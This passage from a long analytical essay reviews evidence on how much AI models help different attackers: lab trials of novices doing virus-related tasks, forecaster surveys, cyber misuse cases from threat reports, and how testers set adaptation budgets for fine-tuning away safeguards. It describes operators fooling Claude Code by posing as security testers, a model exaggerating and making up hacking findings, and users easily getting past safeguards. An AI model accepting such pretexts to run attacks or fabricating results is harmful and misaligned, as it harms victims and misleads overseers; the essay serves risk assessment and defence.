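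The anthrax letters and Aum's attacks are much weaker evidence about who would benefit from a model. Both cases predate language models, when untrained people who wanted to do the same would mostly have failed early and left little trace. The historical record therefore mainly shows who could get far without a model, whereas Δp concerns the difference a model makes. The anthrax letters also don't fit the assumption of an attacker who wants to kill millions. Aum's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, despite the group's training and money, and its deadliest weapon was chemical. This suggests that trained groups may have gaps a model could fill, but also that an untrained person would have many more.

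### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from an eight-week trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

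Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions. Their tasks represented stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

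Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

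Hong and colleagues then broke the work into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which they had specified in advance. It is still more informative than a comparison of four people with five.

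The main result does not show that models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They also recommend testing directly whether an effect lies within safe limits before treating a null result as reassuring.

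The trial is much too small to show whether novices add more risk than PhDs. If the harm is equal, a rise of 0.07 percentage points in novices' chance of success is enough to outweigh any possible gain by PhDs, and a trial of this size cannot rule out a rise of several points. Its tasks also covered only part of an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the stages into one project. A real novice would therefore be less likely to succeed than the trial's percentages suggest, with or without a model.

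### What held the novices back?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Participants who had AI models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those without became more convinced that AI would have helped.

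Some of the models' advice was also wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, which began with choosing materials, a step people could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 participants with models who requested any materials, 56 had appeared to choose correctly, but many had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

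The success rate for the practical part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), whereas the original coding implied 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had chosen correctly and then done as well as those 29, about 25 people would have passed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But it shows that better advice could have meaningfully increased the number who passed without any improvement in the participants' manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

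Participants also may not have got the most out of the models. They received only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. More use might not have helped, because people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A determined attacker might be more persistent than a student paid by the hour, and could ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow.

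### Larger gains on paper

On written and computer tasks, models from the same period helped novices far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, with a technical background and some programming experience, typically did one long computing task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

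Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. On those figures, accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher with models, but novices who had them still gave wrong answers most of the time.

The novices using models still beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had the internet but no models, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not mean that a novice with a model can match an expert with one. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, evidently because some novices did not ask for the right thing or rejected good advice. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

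Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the difference. The kind of task probably explains much of it. Someone answering a written question can copy the model's answer and be right without understanding it. In a laboratory, the same person has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. One undetected mistake can ruin weeks of work, and the main measure in the Active Site trial required success at all three core tasks. That measure also gave only one result per person, and so few people succeeded that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

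Models have improved considerably since then. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory work, and expert virologists score about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% in the test's original study, and Anthropic measured 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In SecureBio's question-based tests that month, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift.

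None of these results measures how novices perform in the lab, and some of the tests have become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks are no longer informative, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. Its figures are best read as a record of how much models could help novices in mid-2025, and they probably understate how much current models can help.

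### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the answers of 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, with those of 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

| | Complete the core tasks with internet only | Complete them with models too |
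|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the exact figures are uncertain, but knowing how to do the work evidently did not make it easy to judge how beginners would do.

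The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This was a modest response to such a surprising result, which makes sense if many of them thought most of the risk came from something other than novices with AI.

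Another answer supports that reading. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without them. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain for novices roughly doubled the estimated total risk. If the risk from novices rises in proportion to their success in such a trial, these figures imply that novices account for about a third of the original 0.3%. This is a rough inference from medians. The forecasters may also have taken novices' success as a sign that experts would benefit more, which would make the novices' share smaller.

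After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure now looks too low, because the forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice that newer models no longer give.

### How could researchers measure uplift for experts?

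In the invented example, PhDs and people with some training matter about as much as novices or more, but researchers know much less about how models affect their laboratory work. No published trial seems to have compared experts doing laboratory work with and without a model. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says such trials are harder because teams of experts are more difficult to recruit than novices, success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. Even the trial on novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

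Experts also differ greatly in experience. Anyone who has barely worked in a laboratory can serve as a novice, but "expert" could mean a recent PhD or someone with twenty years in virology. If researchers split a small number of experts into two groups, one group may do better simply because it has more of the experienced people. Random assignment evens this out when there are enough participants, perhaps a hundred or more, but few studies could recruit that many experts.

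A crossover design needs fewer people because it compares each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with only the internet and another, equally difficult task with both the internet and a model. Half start with the model and half without it, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. The researchers then calculate the difference between each expert's two results and average those differences across the group.

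The gain in precision can be large. Let b be the spread in skill between experts, and w the variation in one expert's score from task to task, both as standard deviations. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimated effect, is:

Two separate groups of n experts each: √(2(b² + w²)/n)

Crossover with n experts in total: √(2w²/n)

Suppose that b is 30 points, w is 10 points and 20 experts take part. Two groups of ten give a standard error of about 14 points, which would hide a true effect of ten points. A crossover with the same 20 people gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the same effect would stand out. The two-group design would need 400 experts to be as precise.

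The formulas assume that nothing carries over from the first task to the second. But an expert who starts with the model may learn something from it that helps later without it. This carryover would make the model look less useful than it is, and varying the order does not fully remove it. Two tasks of equal difficulty are also hard to find, and doing both doubles the time each expert has to give. A crossover therefore suits tasks of a few hours or days better than a project of several months. For experts who would succeed anyway, the researchers would also have to measure the time saved, because their success rate can't rise much.

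### Tests with experts so far

The closest thing to a controlled trial of experts is Anthropic's exercise in writing virus protocols, with results reported in April 2026. The participants had no background in weapons and had 16 hours to work. There were 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the whole procedure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Ten who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, although they could spread the work over four days instead of three. The older model's better result shows how much small groups can vary.

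Mythos Preview also wrote the protocol in five runs without a biologist, and averaged 4.0. On this task a PhD seems to have added little to what the model could do alone, so someone without one might have obtained a protocol of similar quality. This weakens the case for relying on novices' inability to ask good questions, at least where the model has no safeguards. But every protocol contained at least two critical failures, which someone would have had to find and correct before carrying out the work by hand.

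In September 2026, Anthropic described an exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI, and every team used Claude Mythos 5.1. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. No team worked without the model, so the exercise did not measure how much the model helped. It does suggest that a model can close much of the gap between one kind of PhD and another, which matters for a weapons team that lacks a particular specialist.

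Expertise still made a difference in the tests on weapons. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 judged the resulting attack scenarios largely feasible, while plans from Anthropic's STEM fellows, who took part as non-specialists, were rated only marginally feasible. Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, and that others carry them forward. The biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of two out of four, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

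These ratings depend on a handful of people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the company's higher biological threshold, but objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and subjective grading. Only three experts assessed how much the model helps with chemical weapons. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Anthropic had already concluded in June that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That makes it hard to justify testing only novices, even though nobody can yet reliably estimate Δp for expert attackers.

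## What do criminals and state hackers gain from AI models?

An AI model can give attackers skills they lack, for instance by writing malware for someone who can't program. It can also help skilled attackers work faster or against more targets. Novices mainly gain skills, because they have no working method to speed up, while skilled groups can gain in both ways.

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart from an AI security company, separates the two gains for five kinds of attacker:

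| Attacker | Gain in skill | Gain in scale |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Causing harm once they have access to a system | Only the idea of using hacking to cause harm |
| Technical person with no hacking expertise | Running a whole attack | Only the idea of using hacking to cause harm |
| Specialist, such as a cybercrime group | Attacking well-defended targets | Personalised phishing and other crime in bulk |
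| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long, stealthy campaign | Finding and ranking targets |
| State | Entirely new kinds of attack | Far more campaigns at once |

Scale matters in hacking because an attacker can use one method on many victims with little extra work. Suppose a criminal group attacks ten companies a month and breaks into two. If a model lets the group attack 100 companies with the same success rate, it breaks into 20, or 18 more. Suppose a novice also attacks ten companies a month, and the model raises the chance of each break-in from 0.1% to 1%. Both attackers now average ten times as many break-ins, but the novice adds only 0.09 a month. It would take 200 such novices to add as many as the group does.

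This makes a skilled group the natural attacker to assume for many cyber risks. In biology, a single success could be a catastrophe and laboratory work limits how much anyone can speed up, so starting with novices, as developers usually do, makes more sense there.

The cyber argument depends on novices remaining bad at hacking. If the model raised a novice's chance of success to 10% instead of 1%, about 18 novices would match the group. The group also can't grow without limit, since somebody has to negotiate with the victims or sell what it steals.

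### A state group that left most of the work to a model

The best-known case of a gain in scale is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

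The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude Code. They told the model they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

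Human operators still approved the important steps, such as starting a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work.

The group used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools and put its own engineering into connecting them to the model. Anthropic inferred that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. This was a prediction at the time, because the only example was a well-resourced group that had built the connecting software itself.

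### Smaller attackers with similar methods

By September 2026 the prediction looked much better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and observes that anyone can now download software that does much of what the Chinese group's did. Its cyber cases range from a state operation to one person:

| Attacker | What the model did | What people still did |
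|---|---|---|
| Operator linked to Russian state espionage | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rewrote malware that security products had detected | Chose the targets and adjusted the automated workflows |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Did nearly all the work in one theft of data from about 200 organisations | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group with at least two undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, even while its owners were away | Developed the tools, used the results and joined in some break-ins |
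| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Set the limits of each attack and sought access to an unreleased Claude model, without success |
| French-speaking political activist | Helped to write a new exploit and build a search service for stolen personal data | Directed the agents against political organisations and published the data |

The activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them, a campaign that would once have needed a team. The activist paid nothing for the model, using stolen API keys (the credentials that let software use a paid model) throughout the month-long campaign. A tester who assumed a lone attacker with $1,000, the limit of RAND's lowest tier, and allowed only $1,000 of model use would have underestimated this attacker.

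In Anthropic's cases, small groups and individuals did an amount of work that used to require a large team, mostly with familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Anthropic concludes that the main difference between criminals and states is now their intent, because both have access to the same advanced abilities. The cases support a narrower conclusion, because they don't show that a criminal can now do everything a leading intelligence service can, such as placing a spy in a company or preparing for years to attack one well-defended target.

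These attackers were not all beginners, either. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist had built scanning software. The clearest gain in skill was among the ShinyHunters affiliates, who often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. But they belonged to a criminal network that already had ways of making money from stolen data.

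More automation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automation mainly lowers the cost of each attack, which makes more victims worth attacking.

### How much does an attacker's skill matter?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill explain about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

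The tasks attackers gave the model were more informative. Only 54 accounts used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The Chinese espionage group scored 100, although it used no more techniques than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that let the model carry out many steps in a row. A tester who wants to represent a skilled attacker therefore needs comparable software, because testing the model with single questions would miss most of what made this group dangerous.

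Skilled attackers may still succeed more often than unskilled ones, despite the weak correlation. The score measures how concerning an account's use of AI is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will work. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have left out beginners who asked a few questions and gave up.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise.

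### What Google and OpenAI have seen

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported the first malware it had found that used a language model while running, for example to rewrite its own code. The most important case in the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) involves well-known cybercriminals who planned to attack many systems through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that a model helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, but does not think they used its own model, Gemini. The criminals planned the campaign themselves and still needed valid passwords, because the exploit only got them past the second login check. Google worked with the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

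The same report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. APT45 already knew how to hack, and AI let it work at a larger scale. In general, Google's team finds that AI takes over research and routine tasks and leaves people more time for strategy.

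Google's findings from September 2026 include a faster operation in which, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers took over a cloud resource and used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Townsend (2026) describes the wider trend in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. An attacker with that reach can hit as many victims as a state but may still be unable to break into the hardest ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 again describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

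OpenAI's reports describe less dramatic gains. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. One organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to try to make its existing scams more efficient and free of errors.

The contrast with Anthropic's cases may come partly from differences in timing and product. OpenAI published this report before most of the 2026 cases took place, and 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code, which can act on a computer as well as answer questions.

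### What threat reports miss

A developer sees only the misuse it detects among its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages and combine them with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Each company may therefore see only part of an operation. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer can see that use.

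Google has a partial remedy, because its team also investigates break-ins at other organisations and can find signs that attackers used models Google does not own. It recognised AI's role in the criminals' exploit partly from the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. An attacker who removed these signs might have escaped notice.

The people who get caught may also be less careful than the rest. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, left server addresses and passwords exposed. The best state hackers are probably harder to detect, so threat reports may understate how much leading states use AI. Companies also tend to write about their most striking cases, which biases the reports in the other direction. Anthropic says the cases it chose in September 2026 are not typical.

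None of the reports has a control group either. When Anthropic writes that an attack would previously have required a team, it is making an informed judgement about what the attacker could have done without the model, not reporting a measurement. The reports are much better evidence that a certain kind of attacker can do something than of how often it happens or how much the model added.

One good example sets a lower bound on what that attacker can achieve, but it probably understates what they could achieve with the strongest current models. All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos or Fable models.

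### Putting numbers on cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate what AI adds for different attackers. They built nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker and a type of attack. One is about ransomware from a group in OC3, RAND's tier for crime syndicates, and another is about an OC4 operation to disrupt infrastructure. In simplified form, each scenario has this structure:

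Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

This calculation resembles the one for biological risk, but it includes repeated attempts, and AI can change every term. Small gains multiply, so if AI raised each of the four terms by 20%, the expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using past attacks, threat intelligence and a review by experts. They divided each attack into steps and estimated the chance of success at each one. Then they linked these estimates to Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test models on hacking tasks. They asked the experts how much each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.

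Nine security experts answered this question for one scenario by giving estimates with ranges, discussing their disagreements and then estimating again. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

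In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of the time increased the estimated risk. The estimate rose significantly further under the assumption that models could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found no consistent difference between how much low-level and high-level attackers gained. None of the four terms accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. A developer therefore can't pick one attacker for all cyber risks and assume the others gain less.

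The estimates are very uncertain. Experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, which can't exceed 100%. Gains in scale come mainly from more attempts, so the estimates are least certain for the kind of gain that matters most to skilled groups. The simulated experts were also more confident than the human ones and often predicted less uplift, so the scenarios that rely on them may look safer and more precise than they should.

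Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their main aim was to let experts see where they disagree. The estimates for current models also date from 2025, and those that assume a perfect benchmark score are probably now closer to reality.

### Do states gain from a release?

A leading state already has expert hackers, large budgets and sometimes its own AI models. It may also be able to steal a model whose developer keeps the weights private. A new release might therefore add little. For attacker a and the new model M, the gain is:

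Gain(a) = T(M, a) − B(a)

T is the maximum achievable threat, and B is the highest success rate the attacker can reach without M, including with other models. An invented example compares three attackers:

| Attacker | Without the new model | With it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 70% | 75% | 5 |
| Weaker state | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| Novice | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 |

The leading state is the greatest threat, but the weaker state gains the most from the model because it has enough staff and money to use it well and fewer alternatives. Which of them matters more also depends on how often they attack and how much damage they do. If both attacked equally often, but a successful attack by the leading state did five times as much damage, the release would add the same expected harm through each.

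Some evidence suggests that a state with good models of its own would gain little on easier tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared Claude models with Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best Claude model at linking a person's social media accounts in easy and medium cases, but fell behind in hard ones. The gap was much larger when the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit the target in 20% of launches and Kimi K3's in 1.6%. A state that had only Kimi K3 could still gain a lot from a better model for such work.

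States also have more data to give a model. Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, and Anthropic expects AI to help them exploit it. In Anthropic's test, a typical set of social media posts ran to about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview assessed it in 11 minutes. An agency with millions of such files could benefit greatly, even if all its analysts were as good as the model.

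Researchers who work for states seem to want American models. One user whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, with a second model running on an internal network. In 30 days of activity, the company also found about 35 research efforts connected to institutions of adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some biological work could have had both peaceful and military uses. Claude helped these scientists with planning, analysis and writing, while people did the laboratory work. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

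These cases are evidence that people with expertise and state support find the models useful, which counts against the view that states don't need them. They are weaker evidence that the models help these people a lot. Anthropic's filters left a researcher working on bird flu with only the company's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical.

The clearest example of a model filling a gap in a group's skills comes from a weapons cell in northern Yemen. According to Anthropic, the cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It gave several copies of the model different jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it. The cell already had access to hardware and some expertise. It carried out a test launch that appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why.

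Anthropic does not say whether the cell worked for a government, but the cell resembles a weaker state. It had equipment and a long-term programme but too few engineers, whereas a leading state would already have them. The failed launch also shows that something besides the software went wrong, or that the software was not yet good enough.

### Forecasts of a first major attack

Most states have reasons to avoid an attack that could bring retaliation, but terrorists may not. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack that uses AI. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur and sketches two hypothetical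 scenarios. Even if these predictions proved right, a single attack would be poor evidence of which attackers generally gain most from AI.

Other researchers expect slower change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to use AI opportunistically, especially for propaganda and recruitment, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

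Terrorists' preference for cheap and simple tools is a good reason to doubt that they will soon attempt an elaborate biological weapon. It is a weaker reason to expect them to avoid AI-assisted hacking, because ready-made AI agents are now easy to obtain and hacking does not require a laboratory.

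## How does a choice of attacker become a budget for adapting the model?

To test a model against "a small criminal group with $1 million", testers first need to turn that description into an adaptation budget, which specifies the computing power, training data, machine-learning skill, tools, attempts and time available. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Sophisticated attackers may be able to remove a model's safety restrictions, while less sophisticated ones rely on easily available tools and common tricks for getting past refusals.

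This advice leaves the figures to the tester. An invented translation for two attackers might look like this:

| Setting | One person with $1,000 and a week | Skilled group with $1 million and three months |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Up to 220 chip-hours | Up to 220,000 chip-hours |
| Training data | Free public datasets | Public data, plus examples written by paid specialists |
| Machine-learning skill | Follows published recipes | Designs its own training runs |
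| Tools | Free agent software | Custom agent software and specialist programs |
| Attempts on the attacker's own computers | Hundreds | Many thousands |
| Attempts on a live system | A few | A few for each target, after practice on a copy |

### From a description to settings

Computing power is the easiest setting to work out because it has a market price. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) puts eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, at just under $36. That is about $4.50 an hour, so $1,000 buys about 220 hours and $1 million about 220,000. These are upper limits, since an attacker also needs money for data, staff and the attack itself.

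For a given budget, the deadline determines how many chips the attacker needs at once. Magic's policy assumes an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, which is enough to run about 100 H100s the whole time. Spending the same sum in a week would take about 1,300, and an unknown customer might find it hard to rent that many. More time also lets an attacker learn from a failed training run and start again.

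An attacker's skill can't be expressed as a sum of money in the same way. Fine-tuning first appears in the fourth of Zhang's five tiers of technical sophistication, so a test that assumes a less skilled attacker would leave it out, unless that attacker could download a model somebody else had adapted. Testers can imitate a lack of skill by using only published recipes with their default settings, but they will probably still notice a failed run sooner than a beginner would. Recruiting people with the assumed level of skill is more realistic, but slower and more expensive.

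An attacker's access to data and tools depends on both money and contacts. A group with $1 million can pay specialists to write training examples, and a state may have secret material that no company's testers can obtain. The tester also has to decide whether the attacker would build software that guides the model through a long task, as the Chinese espionage group did with Claude Code.

What remains of the money limits the number of attempts. If B is the whole budget, A the amount spent on adapting the model beforehand, n the number of targets and c the cost of one attempt, the attacker can afford k attempts on each target:

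k = (B − A) / (n × c)

Suppose an attacker has $1,000, spends $400 on fine-tuning and pays $2 per attempt. The remaining $600 buys 300 attempts on one target, or three on each of 100 targets. The fine-tuning helps with every target, so an attacker with many targets has more reason to pay for it. Wei and colleagues likewise separate computing power used before an attack, which tends to give the model broadly useful skills, from computing power used during the attack, which helps with the specific task.

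The settings also affect one another. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 33 of its own successful solutions to hacking challenges. Longer training made the model more likely to solve a practice challenge on the first try, but its solutions became more alike, and it did worse when it had many tries. An attacker who expects a single chance should therefore train a model differently from one who can try hundreds of times. A tester who decides on the training before choosing the number of attempts may end up with a model that isn't the best adapted for either attacker.

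### Why the number of attempts depends on the target

An attacker looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. But a live system may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues therefore allow repeated attempts when the attacker can reset the target to its original state, and only one when the attacker can't.

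One attempt is a strict limit, because real attackers often survive a few failures. A more general calculation uses p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d, the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack. If nothing else limits the number of attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is:

P = p / (p + d − pd)

On the live system, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, P is about 9%. Attempts after the first few dozen add almost nothing, because the defenders will nearly always have noticed by then. On the attacker's own computer, where d is zero, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success, and further attempts keep raising it.

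Two attackers with the same model and the same money can therefore differ greatly in how many attempts they get. A criminal who will take any victim can move on to the next company after an alarm, while a spy who needs one ministry's files can't. But the spy may have the time and staff to build a copy of the ministry's systems and practise on it. Wei and colleagues describe a similar method, in which the attacker studies a system, imitates its behaviour and trains the model on the imitation.

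Retries also help only if the attacker can recognise a success. This is usually easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but a flawed laboratory protocol can look just like a correct one until somebody spends weeks trying it. A hundred attempts at writing a protocol therefore help much less than a hundred attempts at breaking into a program. A biology test that counts the best of a hundred answers would overstate the threat from anyone who can't tell which answer is best.

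Wei and colleagues list published hacking tests that allow 3, 5, 10, 12 and 30 tries. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent tries would score 3% with 3 tries and 26% with 30. Neither score measures anyone's maximum achievable threat unless the tester explains which attacker would make that many tries.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is one of the fullest published examples of designing a test around an assumed attacker. Wallace and colleagues assume a skilled attacker who can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. On RAND's scale, that is at or above the upper limit for crime syndicates and within the budget of a standard state operation.

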